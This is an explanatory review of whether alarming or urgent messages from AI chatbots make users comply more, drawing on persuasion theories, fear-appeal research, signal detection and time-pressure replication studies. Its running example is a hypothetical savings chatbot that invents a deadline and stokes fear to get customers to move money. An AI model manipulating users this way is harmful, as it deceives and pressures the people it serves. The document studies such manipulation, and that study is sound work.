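# Does emotional arousal from AI messages increase user compliance?

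## The claim and its terms

Emotional arousal is how activated a person feels, from calm to agitated. Many people who work on advertising, fraud or AI safety assume that when a message makes readers anxious or hurried, they stop thinking and do what it asks. This assumption now affects how developers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because some tests count alarm and urgency as signs that a model is manipulating its users.

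A financial advice chatbot tasked with getting users to switch savings accounts could write: "This account pays 4 per cent and yours pays 3. If you would like to move your savings, the form is below." It could also write: "You are losing money every hour. This account pays 4 per cent, yours pays 3, and the offer closes tonight. Move your savings now, before it is too late." The account, the rates and the request are the same in both messages. According to the claim, more people will move their money after reading the urgent version, because alarm cuts their thinking short.

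Most of the difficulty is in that "because". A closing date gives the user information, and if she believes that the offer ends tonight, she has a reason to act tonight even if she is calm. If users move more savings after the urgent version, we can't tell from the number of transfers whether alarm or the deadline caused the increase.

The claim can be split into three links. The arousal link is that the message raises the reader's arousal. The deliberation link is that arousal reduces deliberation, the effortful weighing of reasons and information before a decision. The compliance link is that less deliberation makes the reader more likely to do what the message asks.

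Any of these can fail while the others hold. The reader may have seen "closes tonight" so often that it no longer alarms her. Or the message does alarm her, but she responds by looking up the bank and phoning her brother, so the alarm makes her deliberate more. Or she does stop thinking, but her automatic answer to anyone who asks about her savings is no. Compliance can also increase after the arousal has passed. *Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004) describes a Polish field experiment in which drivers found what looked like a parking ticket on their windscreen. Those who discovered it was only an advertisement were more likely to agree to a request afterwards than those who were still anxious.

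A hypothetical example shows how the effect can shrink at each step of such a chain. Suppose 100 people read the urgent version. It alarms 50 of them, alarm cuts short the thinking of 20 of those, and 5 of the 20 switch accounts when they otherwise would not have. The message alarmed half its readers but raised switching by only five percentage points. If alarm also led 4 other people to check the small print and decline a switch they would otherwise have made, the net increase would be one point. An experimenter who recorded only whether people switched would probably detect no effect.

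To learn which step in a chain failed, researchers have to take a measurement at each step. Psychologists often call what an experimenter does to participants a "manipulation". Medical researchers call it a "treatment", which is the clearer term here because manipulation is also the subject under study. A treatment check measures whether the treatment produced the intended state, for instance by asking people to rate their anxiety just after they read the message.

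### The terms

Arousal is separate from valence, the psychologists' term for how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged feelings on a circle built from these two dimensions, with pleasure at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135 and displeasure at 180. Anxiety combines high arousal with displeasure, and *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults*, which applies Russell's circle to exercise, places it on the distress side. An experimenter who compares anxious people with calm ones has therefore changed both arousal and valence, and cannot attribute the result to arousal without also testing excited people.

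Even the two dimensions together are coarse. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and can both be intense, yet *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, reports that fearful people see more risk and angry people see less. Anxiety, which the review describes as the response to an uncertain threat, brings an urge to reduce the uncertainty. The savings customer could satisfy that urge by switching at once or by calling the bank.

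The source of an emotion matters as much as its kind. An integral emotion arises from the decision at hand, and an incidental emotion comes from something unrelated. In an example from Lerner and colleagues, someone choosing between investments feels integral fear about losing the money and incidental fear about a speech she has to give later. If the urgent savings message works, it works through integral emotion. An experimenter who shows people a frightening film and then asks them for a favour is studying incidental emotion.

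Findings about one kind of emotion do not necessarily apply to the other. Lerner and colleagues describe a study in which people who were good at understanding emotions let incidental anxiety affect their risk estimates less once they knew its source. Telling the savings customer that her anxiety comes from the message about her savings would give her no reason to set it aside, because the message is about what she is deciding. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) observe in *The Arithmetic of Emotion* that the two kinds of feeling have seldom been studied together, so there is little direct evidence on how they combine.

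Hurry can likewise mean either time pressure or claimed urgency. Time pressure is a real limit on how long a person has to decide, as when an experimenter closes the answer screen after ten seconds. Claimed urgency is a message that says time is short, whether or not it is. The two are easy to confuse. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour by language models, defines false urgency as pressure through phrases such as "must act immediately". Its definition also includes the effect on the user, who loses the time to reflect and check, and acts on impulse. But the message itself doesn't reduce the time available, and the savings customer can still close the window and come back after dinner. Experiments can't test whether she does if the definition already assumes the answer.

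A real ten-second limit mainly bears on the compliance link, because it cuts deliberation directly and shows what people do without it. It cannot reveal whether the words "closes tonight" would have made anybody hurry. (The limit may also make people tense, in which case the experimenter has changed arousal as well.)

Deliberation is hard to observe, so researchers infer it from how long people take, whether they look anything up, or whether strong arguments move them more than weak ones. None of these measures good judgment. Lerner and colleagues cite a study in which people in a bad mood judged teachers less accurately from brief clips, except when a distracting task occupied their minds, which suggests that the extra thinking made their judgments worse. A worried customer may likewise spend an hour going over the same points without making a better choice.

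Compliance means doing what a message asks. Cialdini and Goldstein define it as acquiescence to a request, which may be explicit, like a charity collector's appeal at the door, or implicit, like a political advertisement that promotes a candidate without mentioning voting. If a bank's chatbot asks a customer to move her savings to a new account, she complies by moving them. If she only comes to think the new account is better, that is belief change, and if she keeps chatting with the bot, that is continued engagement. She might do either without moving her savings, or move them only to stop the bot from asking.

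There is evidence that the effect of AI persuasion on people's beliefs is only weakly related to its effect on their compliance. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and give to charity, and also measured their attitudes. In the second experiment, the conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, while support for the petitions rose by a modest 0.15 standard deviations. The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies of the second.

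With only fifteen and eight data points, and little difference in how many signatures the eight strategies won, a moderate relation could have gone undetected. Belief and behaviour also sometimes change together. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional fundraisers and found that the AI's advantage in changing attitudes extended to donations of real money. Still, a study that measures only belief does not show whether people comply.

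### Persuasion and manipulation

The claim matters beyond psychology because many definitions of manipulation rely on it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), describes rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which lets people reflect and succeeds only if the case survives their scrutiny. It describes manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening people's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly describes manipulation as often using emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to bypass deliberative scrutiny. Akbulut and colleagues include appeals to fear and false urgency among the eight manipulative cues they look for in a model's messages, and they regard attempted manipulation as a harm in itself, separate from any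 harm that results if it succeeds.

Definitions of manipulation vary, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most philosophical accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Whether the savings message counts as manipulation depends on which account is used.

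If the bank has set no deadline, the urgent version is manipulative on a trickery account however it affects the reader's thinking, because it aims to give her a false belief and an unwarranted fear. On a pressure account, the chatbot manipulates her if it keeps pressing her until refusing becomes unpleasant, even if she can see exactly what it is doing. Only the bypassing account requires that the message arouse her and that the arousal reduce her deliberation. If either doesn't happen, the invented deadline is still a lie, but testers can no longer justify treating alarm in itself as an attack on reasoning.

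Even if the link to deliberation were confirmed, not every frightening message would be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic pictures of what smoking does do not seem obviously manipulative, even when they tell the smoker nothing new. Fear can be the right response to the facts. If the customer's bank really were about to fail, a message that left her calm would serve her poorly. People can also choose badly when emotion doesn't inform their thinking. Lerner and colleagues describe patients with damage to a part of the brain that joins emotion to thought. These patients kept choosing a risky financial option over a safer one, to the point of bankruptcy, although they understood that the choice was bad.

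### Statistical terms

The standardized effect size, written d, expresses the difference between two group averages in units of the spread within the groups:

d = (average with treatment − average without treatment) / standard deviation

If readers of the urgent message rate their anxiety at 6 out of 10 on average, readers of the neutral one rate theirs at 5, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of readers of the urgent message would be more anxious than the average reader of the neutral one. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

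For yes-or-no outcomes such as a transfer, researchers often report an odds ratio. If 30 of 100 people comply with an urgent message, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If 20 of 100 comply with a neutral one, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.7, and a ratio of 1.0 would mean no difference. Compliance in this example is only 1.5 times as common with the urgent message, but the odds ratio is easy to misread as meaning 1.7 times.

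Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are published more often than studies without them. If twenty laboratories test an effect that does not exist, one will probably find it by chance, and if only that one publishes, the literature contains one study, and it is positive. A registered replication report guards against this by having many laboratories repeat an earlier experiment under a plan they fix and publish in advance. The journal commits to publishing the outcome, so if eighteen of the twenty find nothing, readers learn about all eighteen.

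Intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, including people who ignored their instructions. *Why intention-to-treat matters* explains that random assignment makes the groups comparable, and that removing people afterwards can undo this. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning randomized trials, warns that the danger is greater when the two groups break the rules at different rates, which is to be expected when only one of them faces a time limit. For example, 100 people might have ten seconds to make a decision about their savings, while another 100 have no time limit. If hurry has no effect, 40 in each group might agree to switch. In the hurried group 25 people miss the limit, of whom 20 are careful people who refuse and five agree. If the experimenter drops those 25, 35 of the remaining 75 have agreed, or 47 per cent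 against 40, and hurry appears to have raised compliance by seven points.

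## What theories of persuasion and emotion predict

Psychologists have several theories of how people respond to persuasive, frightening or pushy messages. Each covers only part of how arousal affects deliberation and how deliberation affects compliance, and they often disagree where they overlap. None of them predicts that people always comply more when they think less.

### When people think less

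Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credit two theories with inspiring most of the persuasion research of their time. According to both, people sometimes judge a message by its arguments and sometimes by something quicker to assess.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes to persuasion. They differ in "elaboration", or careful thinking about the information relevant to an issue, which ranges from none at all to scrutiny of every argument. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation and ability. A customer may not care which savings account she has, or she may care a great deal but be unable to follow the terms. If she is both willing and able to think, her view will depend on her assessment of the arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. If she lacks either motivation or ability, any persuasion takes the peripheral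 route, where cues such as the speaker's expertise, the number of arguments or a pleasant feeling can change her attitude without her examining the arguments.

Anything that reduces scrutiny without favouring either side makes it harder to see the strengths of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones. If the new account really pays an extra percentage point, a customer who thinks less about the offer will be less impressed. If the higher rate lasts only a month, she is more likely to miss the catch. Distracting her therefore helps a persuader with a bad case and hurts one with a good case.

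Cues matter more when people think less, but a cue can lead them to reject a request as easily as to accept it. Petty and Cacioppo imagine people hearing the US Treasury Secretary propose a tax increase. One goes to the library and consults tax lawyers. Two others think equally little about the proposal, but one supports it because the Secretary seems credible and the other rejects it because they find any tax increase unacceptable.

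The model does not specify whether alarm reduces thinking. Worry could take up the attention she needs to compare the accounts. But Petty and Cacioppo also expect people to think harder about a message with many personal consequences, and the urgent message stresses what she stands to lose. Alarm could also act as a cue, if she comes to associate the unpleasant feeling with the bank, or bias her thinking towards reasons for switching. Because alarm could play so many roles, the model can explain almost any result afterwards. It makes a firm prediction only when researchers separately measure how much people are thinking, for example by checking whether good arguments persuade them more than bad ones.

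Petty and Cacioppo expect attitudes formed by the peripheral route to fade sooner, give way more easily to counterarguments and predict behaviour less well than attitudes formed by the central route. This may not matter to a persuader who wants a customer to make one transfer tonight, but it would matter to one who wants her to deposit money every month.

In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) proposed the other theory, that people who don't examine arguments rely on simple rules such as "experts are usually right". She tested it on 207 students, who read an interview with a university administrator. He either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for an unwelcome proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Some students expected to discuss that proposal at a later session, while others expected to discuss something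 else.

Students who expected to discuss the proposal changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference. The other students changed their opinions more when he was likable, whether he gave two arguments or six. So the students with less reason to think were easier to persuade than the others if they liked him and harder to persuade if they didn't.

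Chaiken argued that relying on simple rules may, in the long run, make people more likely both to accept conclusions they would rightly have rejected after scrutiny and to reject ones they would rightly have accepted. Her experiment didn't test this directly, since she varied the number of arguments, not whether the conclusion was correct. She also varied how much students had at stake rather than how aroused they were. A separate theory holds that self-control draws on a limited mental resource. This could explain why tired people might think less, but the theory too needs a further assumption to predict what they would then agree to.

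### When the message frightens people

The extended parallel process model is a theory specifically about fear. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) argued that fear itself leads people to reject a message, and that they are persuaded by their beliefs about the threat and their ability to deal with it.

Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes two judgements people make about a warning. They first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. Her example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US health and environment officials urged some 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but most people did little because they didn't feel at risk.

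If the threat does seem serious, people then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. Witte calls these beliefs response efficacy and self-efficacy. As long as efficacy outweighs the threat, people try to control the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends. Once the threat outweighs efficacy, they try to control their fear instead, and may avoid thinking about the subject, deny that the danger is real or decide that somebody is manipulating them. In both cases, people respond more strongly when the threat seems greater.

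More threat can therefore have three different effects, depending on how able people feel to cope. If they feel fully able to cope, acceptance keeps rising with the threat. If they feel helpless, they reject the message from the start. If they feel partly able to cope, acceptance rises until the threat begins to seem unmanageable, which Witte calls the critical point, and then falls.

Witte's model predicts that alarm in the savings message will increase switching if the customer can move her money with a form that takes a minute. If she would have to bring two documents to a branch that has already closed, the same alarm should make her delete the message. The claim that alarm shuts down thinking also predicts more switching when the form is quick, but for a different reason. In Witte's model, the customer switches because she believes the form will solve her problem. She may be wrong, and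 Witte allows that she can make this judgment automatically, but it still depends on whether the remedy seems to work.

Evidence for the model is mixed. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, gave people in Mexico and Chile an online course on diseases linked to smoking, drinking, diet and inactivity. One version described only the threat, and the other two added practical advice before or after it. Among the 230 people in the final analysis, the versions produced no significant differences. However, the model would predict no differences if the advice didn't make people feel more able to change their habits. The researchers also excluded 45 people who had spent less than five seconds on a page of text or video. Some of them may have skipped pages that frightened them, so the exclusion may have removed some of the defensive reactions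 the researchers wanted to study.

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* (Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of an interactive story about drinking. Students who felt more able to limit their drinking also intended to drink less, which fits the model, although these students may have differed in other ways too. Neither giving students control over the story nor making the harm immediate instead of distant detectably raised their confidence that they could limit their drinking.

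Some findings contradict the model. Moussaoui and colleagues describe a four-country study in which smokers who reacted more strongly against cigarette warnings were slightly more likely to try to quit, although in the model, such reactions count as a form of rejection. They also cite a review of the field that found no explanation of fear appeals consistent with the evidence. Meta-analyses can show whether fear appeals work on average, but several explanations are compatible with an average effect.

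### Fear and anger

Appraisal theories hold that an emotion contains a judgement about what is happening, and that people carry that judgement into whatever they consider next. This gives a reason to doubt that equally strong fear and anger would have much the same effect on compliance, as they should if arousal itself caused it.

Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, compared emotions on six kinds of judgement, including how certain a situation seems and who or what controls it. Frightened people see events as uncertain and controlled by circumstances, while angry people feel sure about what happened and see people as in control. Lerner and Keltner therefore expected frightened people to see more risk in new situations and angry people to see less. In their study, people with a fearful disposition made pessimistic judgements about the future, and those with an angry disposition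 made optimistic ones.

*Beyond valence* compared people with different existing dispositions, who may also differ in many other ways. But *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reports the same contrast when experimenters induced the two emotions, and angry participants' risk estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of frightened ones. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* repeated the comparison with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It found that fear increased people's estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, and anger reduced both.

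For the savings customer, the effect of fear would depend on which choice looks dangerous. She may switch if she is afraid of missing out on interest, but she will probably stay where she is if she is afraid of fraud. Anger could make her confident about leaving her current bank if she is angry at the bank, or about refusing to switch if she is angry at the chatbot.

These predictions go a little beyond the evidence. Lerner and Keltner were mainly concerned with incidental emotion, and Han, Lerner and Keltner's *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making* also discusses how feelings from past situations carry over into consumers' judgements of risk and monetary value. The customer's alarm would be integral, because it comes from the message. Also, a person who sees more risk doesn't necessarily do what a message asks.

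It is also unclear whether fear makes people think more or less. The urge to reduce uncertainty could lead the customer to look for more information. But the dissertation *Emotional Certainty and Health Communications* reports three studies supporting the opposite prediction, that emotions linked to uncertainty interfere with processing a message when people find the threat highly relevant to themselves. On this account, people at risk tend to avoid information that might disturb their sense of security. If so, the customer might think less about the message and be less likely to act on it.

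### Pressure and resistance

According to reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people feel an urge to restore a freedom they value when someone threatens it, and the urge is stronger when the freedom matters more to them. If a message threatens their freedom to refuse, they can easily restore it by refusing. "Move your savings now" could therefore put off a customer who would have accepted the neutral version. She might still refuse even if, as is popularly claimed, the message left her agitated and hardly thinking.

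Reactance can also help the persuader. "The offer closes tonight" threatens the customer's freedom to take the account next week, and she can only be sure of getting it by acting now. Two sentences in the same message could therefore push her in opposite directions, and a researcher can make a clear prediction from the theory only by knowing which freedom the customer cares about.

Witte treats reactance as one way people cope with a threat they feel unable to avert. In Brehm's theory, reactance does not require fear, so a cheerful message could provoke it by being pushy.

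### The inverted U

Another idea often cited in support of the claim is that performance improves as arousal rises, up to a point, and then gets worse. The best level of arousal is supposed to be lower for difficult tasks than for easy ones. A badly alarmed customer would be past that point and compare the accounts poorly.

The idea goes back to 1908, when Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose a white box over a black one by giving them electric shocks for mistakes. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, the mice learned faster with stronger shocks. When the difference was harder to see, they learned fastest with medium-strength shocks. But Yerkes and Dodson used only a handful of mice at each level and varied the punishment without measuring arousal. Later psychologists turned the result into a general law about arousal.

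The law is also hard to disprove, because any result fits it unless researchers locate the peak in advance. They can explain an improvement in someone's judgement after alarm by saying she was below the peak, and a decline by saying she was above it.

Older theories of "drive", a concept close to arousal, predict instead that drive strengthens whatever response comes most readily. This helps on simple tasks, where that response is usually right. Sanders and Baron (1975) suggested that even distraction could raise drive and so improve performance on simple tasks. Filling in a short form and deleting a message are both simple, so the customer's habits would determine which one alarm encourages.

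Even if arousal past the peak of the inverted U worsens judgement, it would not necessarily increase compliance, because people with worse judgement may turn down good offers as well as accept bad ones.

### Worse judgement and readier agreement

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons people might agree to a harmful request. They may be bad at telling it from a legitimate one, or they may be inclined to agree to any request.

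Suppose a customer receives many requests. Let H be the rate at which she agrees to legitimate ones and F the rate at which she agrees to harmful ones. Discrimination, d′, and response bias, c, are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, 0.84 for 80 per cent and −0.84 for 20 per cent.

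We can think of the user as forming an impression of how trustworthy each request is. Legitimate requests make a better impression on average than illegitimate ones, but the two kinds overlap, and she agrees whenever the impression is good enough. The distance between the two averages is d′. Her standard for agreeing is c, which is negative if she leans towards yes and positive if she leans towards no.

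Suppose that, when calm, she agrees to 80 per cent of legitimate requests and 20 per cent of harmful ones. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and her c is 0. The table shows what could happen when the requests become urgent.

| Situation | Agrees to legitimate requests | Agrees to harmful requests | Agrees overall, with equal numbers of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calm: d′ = 1.68, c = 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
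| Worse discrimination: d′ = 1.0, c = 0 | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| Leaning towards yes: d′ = 1.68, c = −0.4 | 89% | 33% | 61% |
| Worse discrimination, leaning towards no: d′ = 1.0, c = +0.4 | 54% | 18% | 36% |

If urgency only makes her worse at telling requests apart, she accepts more harmful requests and fewer legitimate ones, and her overall compliance stays at 50 per cent. If it only makes her more inclined to say yes, she tells them apart as well as before and agrees to more of both. In the last row, she is both worse at telling requests apart and more wary, and she agrees to slightly fewer harmful requests than when she was calm.

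Less thinking alone can therefore make people more vulnerable to harmful requests, as people commonly suppose, without making them more compliant in general. The effect on overall compliance also depends on the mix of requests. The loss of discrimination in the second row lowers overall compliance from 74 to 65 per cent if 90 per cent of requests are legitimate, but raises it from 26 to 35 per cent if 90 per cent are harmful.

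An experimenter who used only harmful requests would see agreement rise from 20 per cent to 31 or 33 per cent and could not tell which change had caused it. Testing more people would not help, because a shift in c to −0.34, with no loss of discrimination, also produces 31 per cent agreement to harmful requests. The two changes would differ only in agreement to legitimate requests, which would be 88 per cent after the shift in c and 69 per cent after the loss of discrimination.

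The formulas assume that impressions of legitimate and harmful requests vary by the same amount around their averages. If they don't, a change in her standard alone can look like a change in discrimination.

### Where the predictions differ

Chaiken's argument about the two kinds of mistake implies that less scrutiny will lower d′, while the effect on c will depend on the cues or rules people fall back on. Alarm can raise compliance with both legitimate and harmful requests only if it shifts c towards yes, and reduced thinking doesn't explain why it would.

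Varying the quality of the arguments would show how alarm affects customers' thinking. If alarmed customers scrutinize arguments less, their responses to a good reason for switching and a bad one should differ less than calm customers' responses do. If alarm makes them think harder, their responses should differ more. If alarm works only as a cue, it should shift their responses to both reasons in the same direction by similar amounts.

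Witte's model predicts that the effect of alarm depends on whether the recommended action seems useful and possible. Strong alarm should make customers more likely to switch accounts when the form is quick and the new account looks safe, and less likely when switching looks futile. If alarm simply stopped people from thinking, making switching look useless should affect alarmed customers less than calm ones.

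Comparing fear with equally intense anger would test whether compliance depends on arousal alone. If it does, both emotions should have similar effects. Appraisal theorists would instead expect frightened people to comply more than angry people with a request to take a precaution, such as "protect your savings", and less with a request to make a risky investment.

Reactance theory predicts that pressure works better when the message also leaves people free to refuse. Adding "it is entirely your choice" to the urgent version should persuade some customers whom the pressure would otherwise put off, even if they remain just as alarmed.

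Witte predicts that people who feel only moderately able to act will comply more when mildly alarmed and less when severely alarmed. The inverted U predicts the same curve, so finding it would not by itself support the inverted U. In Witte's model, the fall should disappear once the action is easy and clearly effective. If the fall came from impaired judgement, an easier form would not remove it as long as the accounts were still just as hard to compare.

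## Experiments that limit time or mental resources

If people comply more because they think less, an experimenter should be able to raise compliance without alarming anyone, by giving people too little time to think or by tiring or occupying their minds first. Psychologists and economists have run hundreds of experiments of this kind, but most measure generosity, belief or accuracy rather than agreement to a request.

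### Are hurried people more generous?

The best-known result comes from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), in which David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that deliberation makes them more selfish. Their explanation, the social heuristics hypothesis, is that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, but that people who stop to think about an anonymous, one-off game realise it won't benefit them there.

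In the game, each of four players receives $4 and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, regardless of what each gave. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with $8. If one player keeps her $4 and the others give everything, she ends up with $10 and they end up with $6 each. Each player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do.

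Rand and his colleagues told some players to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least that long. Among the students who obeyed, those who were hurried gave 15.31 percentage points more of their money. National Geographic's *Quick intuitive decisions foster more charity and cooperation than slow calculated ones* quotes Rand as suspecting that emotional appeals might win more cooperation than factual ones.

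But about half of the hurried participants missed the deadline, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. With everyone included, the difference among the students falls to 8.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) from −1.84 to 19.00. The experiment therefore could not rule out that hurry had no effect.

In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) had 21 laboratories in 12 countries repeat the student experiment with 3,596 people. Rand provided the original materials and advised on the plan. At his suggestion the screen showed a countdown, but 65.9 per cent of the hurried group took too long, and 7.5 per cent of the group told to wait answered too soon. The intention-to-treat analysis, which kept everyone, found that the hurried group gave 0.37 points less, with a confidence interval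 from −2.60 to 1.86. The experiment appeared to replicate only when the analysis excluded people who didn't follow the time instructions, in which case the hurried group gave 10.37 points more.

As in the earlier savings example, dropping people who miss the deadline can create such a gap even if hurry affects nobody. Suppose that half of the 100 players in each group are quick and give 80 per cent of their money, while the other half are slow and give 40 per cent, so that the average is 60. If 40 of the quick players but only 10 of the slow ones meet the deadline, the average among those 50 is:

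(40 × 80 + 10 × 40) / 50 = 72 per cent

The other group, in which everybody manages to wait, still averages 60, so hurry seems to have raised giving by 12 points.

Something similar seems to have happened at the University of Copenhagen, one of the 21 laboratories. Its 107 hurried students gave 53.5 per cent of their money on average, compared with 61 per cent in the other group. The 42 who met the deadline gave 73.3 per cent, so the 65 who missed it must have given only about 41 per cent. Leaving out everyone who broke the time rules moved the hurried group's average from 7.5 points below the other group's to 13.3 points above it.

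Including people who took longer than ten seconds cannot account for all of the difference from the original finding, even if they were never hurried and so diluted a real effect. If the deadline raised giving by 10.37 points among the 34.1 per cent who met it and did nothing to the rest, the whole hurried group would have given about 3.5 points more, which is outside the confidence interval. For the effect to be that large among people who met the deadline, the deadline would have to have made those who missed it less generous, as Bouwmeester and colleagues point out. A smaller effect, of up to about five points among people who met the deadline, would still fit the data.

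The instruction did affect how long participants took. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group averaged between 11 and 16 seconds and the other group between 22 and 34. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, Rand accepted that the result raised important questions about whether time pressure causes cooperation. But he considered the data ambiguous and offered further analyses to support a real effect.

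### Deadlines that people meet

One way to settle the dispute is to set a deadline that nearly everyone meets. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) let 935 British adults practise with the on-screen slider beforehand and warned them that they would earn nothing more from the task if they broke the time rule. About 90 per cent of the hurried group answered in time, taking 6.9 seconds on average, so it hardly mattered whether the researchers included those who missed the deadline.

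The results depended on how the researchers explained the game. With the original short instructions, hurried people gave 7.44 points more, counting all participants. The effect was statistically significant on the test the researchers used, although the confidence interval just included zero (−0.22 to 15.10). With longer and more mathematical instructions, hurried people gave 0.49 points less. Isler and colleagues had expected this because they thought analytical instructions would make everyone think. They may be right, but a persuader probably couldn't rely on an effect that disappears when the instructions grow from about 200 words to 730.

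*Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* describes a later, larger experiment by some of the same researchers, with nearly 1,400 people. Compliance with the time limit was again high, with 93.6 per cent of the hurried group answering in time. The hurried group contributed an average of 6.31 tokens out of 10 and the delayed group 6.43, a difference well within what chance could produce.

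Ten seconds may also be too long to prevent thinking. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* makes this objection and adds that in the usual design people can study the instructions for as long as they like before the clock starts. When the study put the time limit on the instruction screen itself, cooperation fell. But people who must read the rules and decide almost at once may not understand what giving would achieve.

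Other studies found effects only in particular conditions. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that time pressure increased cooperation when they presented the game as a competition, but not in the standard way. In *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty*, hurried players of a repeated game cooperated more in the first rounds, but the difference did not last.

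The combined studies do not support the original claim. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand pooled 51 of them in 2016 and found that intuition increased cooperation only where selfishness was always the most profitable choice. In the time-pressure studies of that type, the effect was 4.3 points among people who obeyed the time limits and 1.3 points when everyone was included. *Altruism, fast and slow?*, a meta-analysis of 22 studies of giving with more than 12,000 participants, found an overall effect very close to zero.

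In a larger pool of 82 experiments, cooperation increased by an average of 2.19 points, but most of that increase came from six experiments in which researchers told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Those instructions raised cooperation by about 15 points. The other 76 experiments, which used deadlines, distraction, tiring tasks and other methods, had an average effect of one point, which is not distinguishable from zero. If the true effect is that small, a single study would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

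The six exceptions don't necessarily show that emotion makes people generous, because the experimenters didn't make anyone emotional. They told people to decide with their feelings, and participants may well have taken this as a hint to be nice. If so, they gave more because they understood what the experimenter wanted, which could happen while they were calm.

### What hurry does to information and judgement

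Time limits reliably reduce how much people look at before they decide. Teoh, Cho and Hutcherson (2025), in *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, had people choose between an even split of money and a proposed alternative. The screen hid the participant's and the partner's amounts until the participant moved the cursor over them. Participants had either 1.5 or 10 seconds for each choice.

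When participants alone decided the outcome, they looked at an average of 2.17 amounts if they had ten seconds and 1.39 if they had 1.5 seconds. They saw only one of the two amounts in about 60 per cent of choices under the short limit and 6 per cent under the long one. Hurried participants also made slightly fewer generous choices. This drop was smaller when the partner could veto the decision and leave both with nothing. In that version, hurried participants checked both amounts more often.

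Existing preferences also mattered more under time pressure, with generous and selfish people differing more when they had to hurry. Teoh and colleagues suggest that people who care mainly about themselves look at their own payoff first and may run out of time before they see the other person's. If this explanation is right, hurrying people does not generally make them more likely to agree. A hurried savings customer who looks first at the interest rate might accept an offer that she would have refused after reading the conditions, while one who looks first for drawbacks might refuse a good offer.

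The researchers excluded 239 of the 439 people they recruited, many for giving the same answer almost every time or for choosing without looking at any amounts. Every participant faced both time limits, so these exclusions could not make the hurried group differ from the unhurried one, as they could in the cooperation experiments. But they make it less certain that the findings apply to careless people, who may be the easiest for a persuader to hurry.

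People short of time cannot always rely on a simple rule, either. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, taught 206 people one of two rules for predicting which of two countries would grow faster. One group counted how many of seven economic indicators favoured each country. The other checked the most important indicator and moved on to the next only if the countries tied. The second rule uses less information, so it sounds easier to apply in a hurry.

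But the indicators appeared in a different order each time, so people using the second rule had to search for the one they needed. With only two seconds to answer, they followed their rule much less accurately, while the time limit hardly affected those who counted. In a second experiment, the important indicator was easy to find and counting was difficult, and the pattern reversed. By analogy, a customer in a hurry can follow a simple rule like "check who is really asking" only if the sender's identity is easy to find.

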